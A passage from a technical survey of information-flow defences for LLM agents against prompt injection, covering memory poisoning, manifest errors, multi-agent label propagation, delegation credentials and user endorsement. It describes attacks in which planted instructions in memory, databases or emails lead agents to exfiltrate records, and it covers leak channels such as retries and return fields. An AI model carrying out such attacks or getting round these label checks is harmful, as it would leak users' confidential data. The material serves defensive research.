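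The context must be empty when the proxy restores the budget, because if the salary figures were still in the message list, the agent could send them out with no restriction in force. Clearing the context prevents this, but the agent may also have saved some of the data to a file or to its long-term memory.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how often planted text gets past such a reset. They joined AgentDojo tasks into sequences where the agent started each task with a fresh context but kept its memory, and planted one malicious instruction in the first task of each sequence. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in at least one later task in 15 to 46 percent of the sequences, depending on the memory system. Tuning the instruction to each memory system raised this to between 30 and 71 percent. These agents had no label checks, so the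 figures measure how often the influence survives, not how often ChainCaps would fail.

Storing text in an agent's memory can also hide where it came from. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a web page that suggests resuming a certain workflow. When the agent condenses its notes for storage, it records the suggestion as the user's habit. In a later task, the agent treats the web page's text as the user's history, and no suspicious wording remains for a filter to find.

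The remedy is to store the label with the data. Xu and colleagues keep the source of each memory in a record that the model can't edit, and no claim in a memory gets more authority than its least trusted source. In their tests, this blocked every unauthorised high-risk action if the records were correct. *MemLineage* (2026) attaches labels to memory entries so that the labels persist across sessions. Flowsh does the same for files, so a command that reads a restricted file in a new conversation still takes on the file's restrictions.

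Persistent labels make a reset safer but less useful. The restriction returns as soon as the agent opens a labelled file or recalls a labelled memory, and an agent that relies on its notes will do so often. The drop in false blocks from 45 to 20 percent might therefore be smaller for an agent that labelled everything it kept.

### One wrong entry in a manifest

All these guarantees assume that each source has the right starting budget. If someone mistakenly gives the salary spreadsheet the budget {display, send}, the summary's budget is also {display, send}, and the proxy allows the outside message. Intersection removes a permission only if some other input or tool lacks it, so later steps don't correct the mistake. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* confirmed that ChainCaps releases a secret whose source label is missing or wrong.

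Karunanithi (2026), in *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability*, worked out how such errors add up. If M sources each have an independent chance p of a wrong entry, the chance that at least one of them opens a path out is

1 − (1 − p)ᴹ.

With an error rate of 8 percent, 92 percent of attacks are blocked when tested individually, regardless of the number of tools. But a set of 10 tools, 3 of which read confidential data, has at least one open path 22 percent of the time. With 200 tools, 60 of which read confidential data, this rises to 99 percent. To keep it at 5 percent with 60 such tools, an operator would need an error rate below 1 in 1,000. Karunanithi ran the same tests through ChainCaps and an open version of APPA, and both made the same decision on all 488,400 test paths.

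Errors aren't independent in practice, because an author who misjudges one tool tends to misjudge others. Karunanithi had fifteen language models write manifests for 114 real MCP tools from four services, including GitHub. On average the manifests blocked 89 percent of attacks, but 9 of the 15 sets had at least one open path. Independent errors would have left practically every set open. When the models also received a written policy, 6 sets were still open. With the policy, the three stronger commercial models made only one such error in 279 decisions, but it left one set open. These figures are not rates of successful attack, because an attacker may not find an open path.

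The study counts permissions that the models wrongly left out, which would block legitimate work, but it doesn't measure task completion. In a separate exercise with 19 confidential sources, the fifteen models omitted at least one permitted destination in 114 of 285 decisions when they were given only the tools' descriptions. That number fell to 28 when they were given the organisation's policy.

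## Splitting the work among sub-agents with separate contexts

Clearing an agent's context between tasks restores its tools, but doesn't help when a single task needs both the restricted data and the tools. For such tasks, an operator can have a main agent give parts of the work to sub-agents, each with its own context and tools. If a sub-agent reads that data, only its own context label rises, and the main agent keeps its tools. FIDES uses a quarantined model in a similar way, but a sub-agent can also search, follow links and open further files.

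### Three agents and one returned message

Suppose three agents handle the meeting request from the earlier sections. A coordinator takes the user's request, a mail agent reads the mailbox, and a calendar agent creates events. The table shows each agent's context label after each step.

| Step | Coordinator | Mail agent | Calendar agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | (trusted, public) | (trusted, public) | (trusted, public) |
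| The mail agent reads three emails | (trusted, public) | (untrusted, secret) | (trusted, public) |
| The mail agent returns the proposal's text | (untrusted, secret) | (untrusted, secret) | (trusted, public) |
| The coordinator passes on the details | (untrusted, secret) | (untrusted, secret) | (untrusted, secret) |

After the second step, the coordinator can still pay a bill or start other work. Once the mail agent's text enters the coordinator's context, the coordinator loses the same tools as an agent that had read the emails itself, even if the text is only a summary. By the last step, the calendar agent can't create the event either.

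If no program carries labels from one agent to the next, the coordinator keeps its tools, but an attacker can exploit the missing labels. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with three agents that each ran CaMeL. In CaMeL, a privileged model writes the program for the whole task before the agent reads any data, so the data can't add steps. The user asked for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, the coordinator had a quarantined model summarise them, and a notification agent was supposed to send the summary.

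The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the records to an outside address. The instruction didn't change the database agent's program or the coordinator's. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the notification agent, whose privileged model treats every request as coming from its user. That model wrote a program that sent the Slack message and then emailed the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents with one untrusted tool can fail in this way for some request.

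They close the gap by splitting each message between agents into an instruction and a set of named variables. The instruction must not depend on any tool's output. Everything derived from tools goes in the variables, which the receiving privileged model can't see. The coordinator can then tell the notification agent to send Julie the contents of a variable. The data can still determine which of several planned branches the program takes, but it can't add a new one.

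To test this, the researchers divided the tools in each AgentDojo suite among two to four sub-agents under a coordinator. The division did not measurably reduce task completion. Without any defence, five models completed an average of 71.7 percent of the tasks when the tools were divided and 71.0 percent as single agents. The average attack success rate was 12.9 percent without a defence, 0.2 percent with CaMeL inside each agent, and zero when the two-part messages were added.

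On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks for a coordinator and four sub-agents, running CaMeL inside each agent lowered completion by 21.6 points on average. The two-part messages lowered it by a further 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most of the loss therefore came from hiding data within each agent rather than from protecting the messages between agents. Rules about where data may go, which these tests did not use, would probably have lowered completion further.

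### Simulating how labels spread

An operator who lets labels travel between agents can still choose which agents talk to each other. Gregory and colleagues simulated how much that choice matters, without using a language model. Each simulated task is a random graph of tool calls in which some calls need the results of others, with roughly as many of these dependencies as calls. The program assigns each call to a random agent and runs the calls in many valid orders.

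Some calls introduce a sensitive label. An agent acquires the label if it makes such a call or receives a labelled result, even just to pass it along, and never loses it. The researchers compared a star, a hierarchy, a ring, a full mesh and five random layouts. In the star, all results pass through one coordinator. In the full mesh, every agent can send results directly to every other.

They define the loss for a task as

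L = calls that introduce the sensitive label or run under it ÷ all calls.

They also calculate L for an ideal layout that has exactly the direct links the task needs. The avoidable loss is the difference between a layout's L and the ideal layout's L.

L is only a proxy for task failures. A policy may still permit a call made under a sensitive label, as in AgentDojo's travel suite, but a single refused call can make a whole task fail. A loss of 30 percent in the simulation therefore doesn't mean that agents would fail 30 percent of their tasks.

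A single agent gives a useful comparison. If s of its m calls are sensitive and they fall at random points in the task, every call from the first sensitive one onward counts, so the expected loss is

s(m + 1) ÷ ((s + 1)m).

With 4 sensitive calls out of 20, this is 84 percent. No layout can bring the loss below 20 percent, because the sensitive calls always count toward it. Any team of agents therefore loses between 20 and 84 percent. The table shows how far the standard layouts with five working agents were from the ideal.

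| Layout | Route that results take | Avoidable loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Star | Through one coordinator | About 5 |
| Hierarchy | Through managers and a supervisor | About 4 |
| Ring | From neighbour to neighbour | About 3 |
| Full mesh | Directly | About 0 |

The star does worst because it has the same problem as the coordinator in the meeting example. Once the central agent has passed on one sensitive result, everything it passes on later carries the label too. In the hierarchy, two agents under the same manager can exchange results without involving the supervisor, which presumably explains why it loses slightly less. Developers commonly use a coordinator with specialised sub-agents, so the worst layout in the simulation is also likely in practice.

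In a separate set of runs, the researchers marked one call as sensitive and varied the task length from 4 to 20 calls. In layouts without direct links, the avoidable loss grew with task length. A longer task has more results to pass around, so more of them go through agents that don't need them.

Across nine layouts, loss fell as link density (the share of possible links that a layout contains) increased, with a rank correlation of −0.96. Loss rose with the average number of steps between two agents, with a correlation of up to 0.87. The direction of these results is more reliable than the exact figures, because there were only nine layouts and the random ones were each drawn only once.

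Adding agents reduced the loss as well, because each additional context keeps some calls away from the label. But in a full mesh of n agents, an operator has to monitor

n(n − 1) ÷ 2 links,

which is 10 links for 5 agents and 190 for 20. Four times as many agents therefore means 19 times as many links. A ring grows only from 5 links to 20.

Gregory and colleagues suggest a sparser random layout as a compromise. If each link exists with a probability of 0.3, the layout needs 70 percent fewer links than a mesh on average, and they report that it can come close to the mesh's performance. However, the five-agent layout they drew with that probability happened to contain 70 percent of all possible links, so it achieved its good result with only 30 percent fewer links than a mesh.

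Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents is a less demanding measure. For example, one banking agent could make every call that reads financial records. Concentrating the tools this way lowered the loss in every layout, but it helped the ideal layout most, so the avoidable part of the loss grew in the others. The simulation doesn't include errors from models misunderstanding each other or leaving out details, which would have more opportunities to occur with more agents.

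### Sub-agents that return a sealed result

The simulation assumes that an agent sees everything it passes along. Programming-language researchers had already found a way to avoid this. *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* (Buiras, Stefan and Russo, 2015) describes LIO, a Haskell library that keeps one current label for a running program, much like an agent's context label. The program may write only to destinations labeled at or above its current label.

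LIO limits label creep with an operation called toLabeled, which works as follows.

1. The program saves its current label, c.
2. It runs a smaller computation, whose label can rise to c′ as it reads restricted data.
3. It seals the result in a value with the label c′.
4. It restores the label c and continues with the sealed value.

The program can store the value or pass it on without changing its own label, but opening the value raises the program's label to c ⊔ c′. *From Fine- to Coarse-Grained Dynamic Information Flow Control and Back* (2022) explains that returning the result unsealed would be a leak, because the outer program would hold a secret under a public label.

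*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) applies this operation to agents in a system called ELBA. An ELBA agent acts by writing short Haskell programs. Before running a program, the system checks its type, which specifies the kind of result it produces and the effects it may have. If a program calls another agent inside toLabeled, that sub-agent's answer comes back sealed.

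Suppose the user wants to send a colleague a direct message based on a web page. The main agent starts a sub-agent inside toLabeled to write the message. The sub-agent reads the page, which lowers the integrity of its context, and returns the message as a sealed value. The main agent passes this value, unopened, to a sending tool along with the recipient's name. The tool checks the labels against its rules for recipients and contents, then sends the message or refuses.

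The sub-agent keeps its tools while it reads, and the program checks the sub-agent's current label at each tool call. The sub-agent could follow a link on the page and read a second page before writing the message. But it couldn't use a tool that requires a trusted context, so a planted instruction to remove someone from the workspace would fail.

### ELBA on the Slack tasks

Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with single-agent CaMeL on AgentDojo's Slack suite, where the ordinary agent in the FIDES experiments had lost the largest share of its tasks. Their policy lowers a context's privileges to those of whatever source it reads, as LOMAC did for programs. The table shows how many of the 21 tasks each system completed when there were no attacks.

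| Model | ELBA, no policy | ELBA, with policy | CaMeL, no policy | CaMeL, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16 | 10 | 17 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 14 | 8 | 13 | 4 |

Across the four models, ELBA completed 76 percent of the tasks without the policy and 44 percent with it, a retention rate of 58 percent. CaMeL fell from 73 to 24 percent, retaining a third. With only 21 tasks, the gaps between the two systems are imprecise for individual models. But ELBA also completed more tasks than CaMeL in the runs with attacks, which covered 105 task-attack pairs. Under AgentDojo's direct attack with policies on, the 95 percent confidence interval for ELBA's lead was above zero for every model.

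ELBA's advantage probably comes from letting agents look at data before deciding what to do, whereas CaMeL fixes the program in advance. This also makes ELBA slower, with a total running time about three times CaMeL's.

ELBA's results don't show that sub-agents recover more work than hidden variables. FIDES with o1, a much older model, completed 54.3 percent of the Slack tasks. But the two systems' policies differ, and nobody has run both under the same rules with the same model.

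None of AgentDojo's 105 attacks succeeded against either system, even with the policies off, so those attacks couldn't test the policies. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a worst case. Whenever a sub-agent's input contained the attacker's marker, their program deleted the sub-agent's real task and gave it only the input, so that it carried out the attacker's instructions. They ran all 105 pairs seven times.

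| Model | Attack success, no policy (%) | Attack success, with policy (%) | Completion, no policy (%) | Completion, with policy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.2 | 0 | 71.2 | 47.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.4 | 0 | 75.8 | 42.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.5 | 0 | 75.9 | 46.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.5 | 0 | 67.2 | 40.0 |

The zeros exclude 29 of the 2,940 runs with the policy. AgentDojo scored these 29 as successful attacks because the agent opened a fixed web address, but the researchers reviewed each one and found no breach of the policy. The result is stronger evidence than a test with stock attacks, because it doesn't depend on a model recognising the attack. However, it covers only what the policy forbids, and the policy lowered the agents' task completion by 23 to 33 points.

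### Credentials that can only narrow

An ELBA agent can give a sub-agent stricter rules than its own but not looser ones, because the sub-agent's program must fit the type that the calling program requires. Signed credentials can enforce the same limit in systems that don't check types. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends this because an agent that only has to summarise something shouldn't inherit the coordinator's right to change files. It suggests macaroons, which are credentials to which a holder can add conditions, such as a time limit or a permitted recipient.

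Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, give each agent a grant that lists its purpose, the data labels it may handle, the operations it may perform, the destinations it may use and how many further levels of delegation it may create. A sub-agent's grant must satisfy

labels′ ⊆ labels, operations′ ⊆ operations, destinations′ ⊆ destinations, depth′ < depth,

where the primes mark the new grant, and its purpose must fall within the parent's purpose. No chain of delegation can therefore go beyond what the user first allowed. If the user cancels the task, the program also revokes every grant derived from it, so a sub-agent that wakes up late can't continue.

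For example, a coordinator summarising a confidential contract might be allowed to read, rewrite and delegate, and to send text to the user or an internal store. It lets a formatting agent only rewrite text and send it to the user. If a malicious clause in the contract instructs the formatter to send the terms to an outside web address, the program blocks the transfer because that address isn't one of the formatter's permitted destinations. The formatter also can't create a helper with access to the address.

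*AGENTCAP* (2026) treats a request for wider permissions as malformed, so no policy can approve it by mistake. Each delegating agent signs the credential it issues. To verify a chain of credentials, the program checks every signature and revocation back to the original credential. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that such chains can't increase authority if credentials list the actual permissions and the program checks each delegation. However, narrowing each sub-agent's permissions separately doesn't enforce a shared limit. For example, two sub-agents that can each spend the same $100 could spend $200 in total.

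In 90 multi-step runs with Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, DelegateGuard reduced leaks from 38 to 9 of the 45 attacked runs, and the agents completed all 45 harmless tasks. The completion rate was perfect partly because each task needed only one known destination, which the grant included. The test doesn't show what happens when a sub-agent discovers halfway through a task that it needs a permission nobody foresaw.

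In a companion test with scripted agents, a fixed list of allowed destinations stopped leaks as well as DelegateGuard did. Narrowing helped in other cases, where DelegateGuard blocked all 10 attempts either to act after a cancellation or to send the wrong data to an approved destination, all of which the fixed list allowed. Both still rely on the initial grant. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary outside address to it, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded.

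Narrow credentials limit what a hijacked sub-agent can do, but they don't restore any tools to a coordinator that has read the sub-agent's answer. They also can't block harmful messages to a permitted destination while allowing legitimate ones. All nine remaining leaks came from a code-review task in which the agent was supposed to post a public comment, and the comment could contain the secret. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor that ignores the content and amount of data can prevent such leaks.

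### What comes back from a sub-agent

The return message has the same weakness, because the coordinator must be allowed to receive it. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when the coordinator reads short answers but keeps all its tools. The coordinator sends each tool's output to a separate worker and states in advance which fields the worker should return, such as a list of names and email addresses. The worker can call further tools to fill them in. The coordinator accepts the answer if it is valid JSON, a standard format for structured data.

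The full system also has a model that approves or refuses the workers' consequential calls and another that removes instructions from suspicious data. The results are for AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini.

| Version | Completion without attack (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.5 | 30.7 |
| Separate contexts only | 56.1 | 2.2 |
| Full system | 64.4 | 0.8 |

Separate contexts alone prevented most of the attacks and lowered task completion by about 7 points. The strict label rules lowered it far more, though they were tested with other models. The full system removed the 7-point loss but used four times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) as the undefended agent.

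The operator gives up the guarantee. A field meant for a name can contain "Alice" followed by an instruction, and the main agent will read both. Wen and colleagues identify these text fields as the main remaining route for attacks. When they used a second model to refine attacks against the full system, the overall success rate rose to 2.1 percent and the rate in banking to 6.9 percent. Restricting answers to a Boolean or a fixed list would close this route, but the main agent would lose as much detail as it does with a quarantined model.

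Whether a sealed answer arrives can also leak information. If a sub-agent stops without answering when a secret number is above a certain value, and otherwise finishes, the coordinator learns whether the number is above that value without opening anything. *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions* (2012) acknowledges this kind of leak in LIO and suggests limiting which data a computation may read.

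Leaking one bit may be tolerable, but *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows how repetition makes the leak worse. CaMeL runs inside an ordinary program that retries after a failure and doesn't track labels. An attacker who can make a failure depend on a secret could use the retries to extract the whole secret, one bit at a time.

Garby and colleagues therefore put the retry loop and the agents into one small language that tracks labels throughout. A program in this language can copy a conversation, clear the copy and use it to read untrusted data, which amounts to creating a sub-agent. They have a computer-checked proof that secrets can't affect the public results of any such program, except that an observer may learn something from whether a run finishes. On AgentDojo's banking suite, their agent resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks and completed about as many tasks as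 CaMeL did with its policy checks off.

Agents that share files have another return channel. One agent can write a secret to disk, and another with web access can read the file and send it out, without either breaking its own rules. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) close this channel in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* by labelling shared files, as Flowsh does.

In a small test of coding tasks, their system stopped all 12 multi-step attacks and allowed all 12 legitimate workflows, while a single on-off restriction refused 10 of the workflows. This difference comes more from the system's four levels of trust than from its separate agents. The levels let an agent that has read an outsider's bug report still edit files and run isolated tests.

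### Where dividing the work stops helping

Even the ideal layout in the simulation by Gregory and colleagues has some loss. With 10 sensitive calls out of 20, at least half of all calls count toward this loss in any layout, as does every call that uses a sensitive result. More agents and better links can keep the label off unrelated work, but not off work that depends on the restricted data.

The same limit applies to AgentDojo's Slack suite. Costa and colleagues count 12 of the 21 tasks as data-independent, so a coordinator can plan them and pass sealed values between agents. ELBA completed 8 to 10 tasks with its policy on, so better models and clearer instructions might recover a few more. In the other nine tasks, the right action depends on what someone else wrote.

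The meeting request is also of this kind. The coordinator could pass the details along in a sealed value, but, as in FIDES, it would still need permission to act on one untrusted bit and to let an untrusted email set the time and guest list. The operator can give that permission in advance with a rule, or the agent can ask the user for it.

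## Asking the user to vouch for data or to approve actions

For the meeting request, the user can give the missing permission by reviewing and approving either the email or the event the agent wants to create. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, an agent that asks for these approvals and plans its work to need as few as possible. It extends FIDES, which keeps untrusted text out of the main model's context. The researchers also argue that earlier studies overstated the drawbacks of one-way restrictions by ignoring the supervision that an unrestricted agent needs.

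### Giving both agents the same amount of help

Earlier cost figures compare the completion rate of a restricted agent, which gets no help after a refusal, with that of an agent that can make any tool call. In effect, the first agent has no supervisor and the second has one who approves everything. Kolluri and colleagues object that real agents don't work like that. For example, GitHub Copilot in the Visual Studio Code editor reads files without asking, but by default it asks the user before taking other kinds of action.

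Without help from the user, the unrestricted agent can finish only tasks that need no consequential action. With OpenAI's o3-mini, it completed 24.3 percent of the AgentDojo tasks. The agent with basic taint tracking completed 35.5 percent, also without help, because the program could allow a call without asking whenever the labels showed that the call complied with the policy.

Whether this is the right measure depends on how people run their agents. Visual Studio Code requires manual approval by default, but users can instead let a language model judge each call, or allow every call without confirmation (*Manage approvals and permissions*). GitHub (2026) has also released a preview of Autopilot, a setting in which agents approve their own actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and classed 80 of them as cases of automatic approval. People who work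 this way run the unrestricted agent unsupervised, so the usual comparison correctly describes the tasks they would lose by turning on label checks. They would also gain the most security, since only the model's own resistance now protects them from prompt injection.

### Counting interventions

Kolluri and colleagues call each decision that the agent needs from a person an intervention. If v is the number of interventions in a run, then for n tasks

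TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v ≤ k) ÷ n.

TCR@0 is the task completion rate (TCR) when the agent works alone, and TCR@∞ is the rate with unlimited approvals. The intervention load is the sum of v over all completed tasks.

| Task | Interventions | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Count today's appointments | 0 | Yes |
| Create the Friday meeting | 1 | Yes |
| Share three files with a new colleague | 3 | Yes |
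| Pay a bill from an emailed invoice | 6 | No |

TCR@0 is 25 percent, TCR@1 and TCR@2 are both 50 percent, and TCR@3 is 75 percent. Allowing more than three approvals doesn't raise the rate, so TCR@∞ is also 75 percent. The load is 0 + 1 + 3 = 4.

The load doesn't count the six interventions in the failed task. Kolluri and colleagues found that in most failed runs the agent kept repeating actions that broke the policy, and they expect a person would notice the lack of progress and stop it. That seems reasonable, but the person would still have answered a few pointless questions first, so the load understates how often an agent interrupts its user. It also favours agents that fail at the tasks needing the most approvals. A low load therefore means little unless the agent completes about as many tasks as the one it is compared with.

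As in the team's earlier figures, the approvals are only assumed, and no people took part in these measurements.

### One endorsement or ten approvals

As in FIDES, the main model can open a variable that holds untrusted text, but this makes the context untrusted. The user must then approve each later call that requires a trusted context. Before opening the variable, the model can instead ask the user to endorse its contents. If the user agrees, the program relabels the text as trusted, and the agent can keep using its tools without those approvals.

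Kolluri and colleagues illustrate the difference with a harmless email that contains a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential action. The agent can carry out all ten after one question if the user endorses the email, but needs ten approvals if it opens the email without endorsement.

Endorsement doesn't reduce how often the user is asked when the agent needs only one restricted action. In the meeting request, the agent can open the three emails, request the event and have the user approve Friday at 3 pm with Alice and Charlie. Prudentia therefore instructs the model to seek endorsement only if it expects to make more than one restricted call afterwards.

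An agent can finish some tasks without asking the user anything. In one AgentDojo run, the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a link for resetting a password. The agent opened the appointment descriptions and an email without endorsement because it only had to report their contents. It finished with no interventions, but nobody had checked the link. The search had also returned an email with a similar sender name at a different domain, and no rule would have stopped the agent from passing on a link from that email.

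The two kinds of question expose the user to different risks if the data is hostile. Suppose an attacker has added an eleventh item to the to-do list, an instruction to send the customer database to an outside address. With separate approvals, the agent asks the user about this action on its own and names the tool and the recipient. If the user approves it by mistake, the agent carries out one harmful action but needs another approval for the next.

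With endorsement, the user has to notice the harmful item in the text of the email before the agent has proposed anything. A user who misses it gives the agent permission to follow the whole email. Although endorsement concerns only integrity, this mistake can also leak secrets, because endorsing the attacker's email keeps the context trusted, and the AgentDojo policy lets an agent with a trusted context email secrets to anyone.

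A small calculation shows how the risks compare. Suppose the attacker plants three harmful actions, and the user has a 10 percent chance of missing each hostile request, independently of the others. With approvals, the chance that at least one action goes through is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27,

but the chance that all three do is only 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. If the user also has a 10 percent chance of wrongly endorsing the email, the chance that all three go through is 1 in 10. Approvals let some harm through more often, while endorsement makes the worst outcome much more likely. In practice the mistakes wouldn't be independent, and a user who has just approved ten similar actions may look less closely at the eleventh.

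Prudentia's instructions are to minimize interventions, without weighing these risks, so it asks for endorsement before two payments just as it does before two calendar entries. An operator might prefer the extra question for payments.

*PerMIT* (2026), a design for agents with long-term memory, narrows endorsement to one value and one tool. The user could vouch for an account number in a payment without vouching for the rest of the email. The program stores the answer for as long as it keeps the value, so the user needn't repeat it. But ten to-do items with ten different values could again require ten questions. *PerMIT* also acknowledges that text on the screen can influence what the user types next, which the program treats as trusted. A persuasive email could get past any form of endorsement this way.

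An older version of Visual Studio Code's agent, which Microsoft plans to remove in February 2027, has a related approval step for data. The user decides separately whether the agent may contact a web address and whether the text it fetches may enter the context. Approving the text doesn't label it as trusted, because this version has no such labels, but the step prompts the user to inspect the text before the model reads it.

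### Why there is no blanket declassification

Prudentia does not similarly ask the user to mark confidential data as public. Kolluri and colleagues left this out because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, and approval of a specific call accounts for it better.

An example from Microsoft shows why. Alex asks an agent to handle unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't supposed to know the figures yet, has asked about them. After the agent has read both emails, only Alex may read everything in its context:

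{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

A reply to Marco therefore needs Alex's approval. Alex may be willing to send Marco a reply that leaves out the figures, or to send Priya a reply that discusses them. If Alex instead declassified Priya's whole email, the agent could send the figures to anybody. When the agent asks to send a specific message to Marco, Alex can see the recipient and the text, and needs both to decide.

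The same argument partly applies to endorsement. A user might trust a colleague's email enough to put its dates in a calendar but not enough to pay an invoice attached to it. Prudentia gives up this precision for integrity so that users have fewer questions to answer.

### Telling the planner the policy

FIDES doesn't tell its main model which calls the program will refuse, so the model may open an email to check a detail it could have passed along unread, and needlessly lose its tools. Prudentia adds each tool's policy to the tool's description and tells the model whether its context is still trusted. Worked examples in the model's instructions show what it loses by opening a variable.

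Before opening one, the model must also write a plan that explains why it needs to see the text, why a query to the quarantined model wouldn't be enough, and which restricted calls will follow. This encourages the model to do things in a better order. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a bill recorded in the company's own database and to look through outside emails for complaints. The agent needs approval for the payment only if it reads the emails first.

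Once the model opens a variable without endorsement, Prudentia opens all the others too. Kolluri and colleagues reason that the context is already untrusted, so hiding the rest no longer reduces the number of interventions. This is probably right for tools that require a trusted context. But the other variables may hold private data, and reading them shrinks the set of people the agent may message. An agent that still has to send an email could then need an extra approval.

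Prudentia enforces the policy with the same checks as FIDES. A bad plan can lead the model to ask the user an unnecessary question or fail the task, but the checks still block forbidden calls. Kravchenko and colleagues object that the model has to improvise its own way around a refusal, whereas APPA offers it approved recovery plans.

### Fewer questions on AgentDojo

Kolluri and colleagues ran four agents on AgentDojo with the labels and policies from the FIDES experiments, and repeated each experiment five times. The ordinary agent, which has no labels, needs approval for every consequential action. The other three need it only when a call breaks the policy or, in Prudentia's case, when the model requests an endorsement. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed without interventions.

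| Model | Approval for every consequential action (%) | Basic taint tracking (%) | FIDES (%) | Prudentia (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0 | 38.4 | 50.3 | 42.5 |
| o3-mini | 24.3 | 35.5 | 50.1 | 59.1 |
| o4-mini | 32.8 | 42.5 | 53.2 | 59.4 |
| GPT-5 | 35.1 | 43.4 | 57.1 | 72.7 |

With each of the three reasoning models, Prudentia completed more tasks without interventions than FIDES did. Endorsement can't explain this, since asking the user for it counts as an intervention, so the gain must come from better planning. The breakdown by task type supports this. On data-independent tasks, where the agent never needs to read the untrusted text itself, Prudentia's completion rate without interventions was up to 25 percentage points higher than FIDES's.

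With GPT-5 and no human help, Prudentia completed 72.7 percent of tasks, about as many as the ordinary agent completed when every call was allowed (72.3 percent). So for this model, most of the benchmark's original loss of completed tasks has disappeared. Some loss remains, because Prudentia completed 80.0 percent with unlimited interventions. The 72.7 percent result is also within 7 points of the 79 percent that Costa and colleagues expected of an ideal agent.

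GPT-4o did worse with Prudentia than with FIDES. Prudentia's instructions are several pages long and require the model to predict the consequences of its own plan, which may have been too difficult for this older model. The trend across the four models suggests that current models would do at least as well as GPT-5, but the paper has no results for them.

The next table gives the intervention loads, followed in brackets by the completion rates with unlimited interventions.

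| Model | Approval for every consequential action | Basic taint tracking | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4 (72.2%) | 39.4 (72.2%) | 7.8 (56.3%) | 23.8 (61.4%) |
| o3-mini | 48.2 (62.5%) | 32.4 (62.5%) | 18.8 (64.3%) | 16.4 (69.8%) |
| o4-mini | 48.6 (70.1%) | 34.6 (70.1%) | 36.8 (75.7%) | 19.2 (73.2%) |
| GPT-5 | 52.0 (72.3%) | 40.4 (72.3%) | 41.3 (78.9%) | 7.3 (80.0%) |

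With o4-mini, Prudentia completed 73.2 percent of tasks at a load of 19.2, and FIDES completed 75.7 percent at a load of 36.8. The 2.5-point difference in completion is two or three tasks, well within the variation between runs. Because the load counts only completed tasks, Prudentia's lower completion rate reduces its load slightly, but two or three tasks can hardly account for 17.6 fewer interventions. The contrast is larger with GPT-5, where Prudentia needed about one intervention for every 11 completed tasks, compared with one for every two with FIDES.

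FIDES's lowest load, 7.8 with GPT-4o, shows the weakness of this measure. The total excludes interventions in failed tasks, and FIDES's completion rate with that model was 16 points lower than the ordinary agent's.

Agents complete considerably more tasks when the user is willing to answer one question per task. With GPT-5 and basic taint tracking, the completion rate rises from 43.4 percent with no interventions to 66.2 percent with at most one. Across the four models, this single intervention recovers 79 to 86 percent of the tasks that unlimited approvals would recover. The agent without labels gains even more, reaching 63.2 percent with GPT-5, 3 points below the agent with basic taint tracking. Basic label checks therefore have a large advantage only when the user doesn't want to answer any questions.

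Asking the user fewer questions also gives them fewer chances to catch mistakes that no attacker caused. Kolluri and colleagues note that label checks can replace approvals only as a defence against attacks. If the agent misreads a trusted record and pays the wrong amount, the payment complies with the policy and goes through without anyone reviewing it. An operator who wants a person to catch such errors must keep some of the approvals that the loads above leave out.

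Prudentia also takes longer and costs more. The average o4-mini task needed between 7 and 12 model turns, depending on the suite, compared with 3 to 8 for FIDES. With GPT-4o, a task cost 3.9 to 6.3 cents, about twice as much as with FIDES. A few cents is little compared with the cost of a person's time, but with GPT-4o, Prudentia also completed fewer tasks without help than FIDES and had a higher load. Microsoft still lists policy-aware planning as future work for its products.

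### Browser tasks that need no questions

Prudentia did even better on WASP, a benchmark for agents that operate a web browser. WASP uses simulated versions of Reddit and GitLab, a site for software projects. The user asks the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, and an attacker has planted instructions in a post or an issue. There are 12 attack goals on GitLab and 9 on Reddit. Each goal comes in two forms, and each form is tested with both user tasks, which makes 48 test cases on GitLab and 36 on Reddit.

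The agent receives each page as a structured text description. Kolluri and colleagues marked all user-written content as untrusted and replaced it with variables, but left the site's own buttons and text boxes visible. Clicking, typing and following links required a trusted context, while scrolling didn't.

| Model and site | Ordinary agent diverted by the attack (%) | Approvals per task, ordinary agent | Completion, ordinary agent (%) | Completion, Prudentia (%) |
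|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GitLab | 20.8 | 2.87 | 64.6 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4o, Reddit | 47.2 | 1.56 | 36.1 | 55.6 |
| o1, GitLab | 29.2 | 3.08 | 62.5 | 85.4 |
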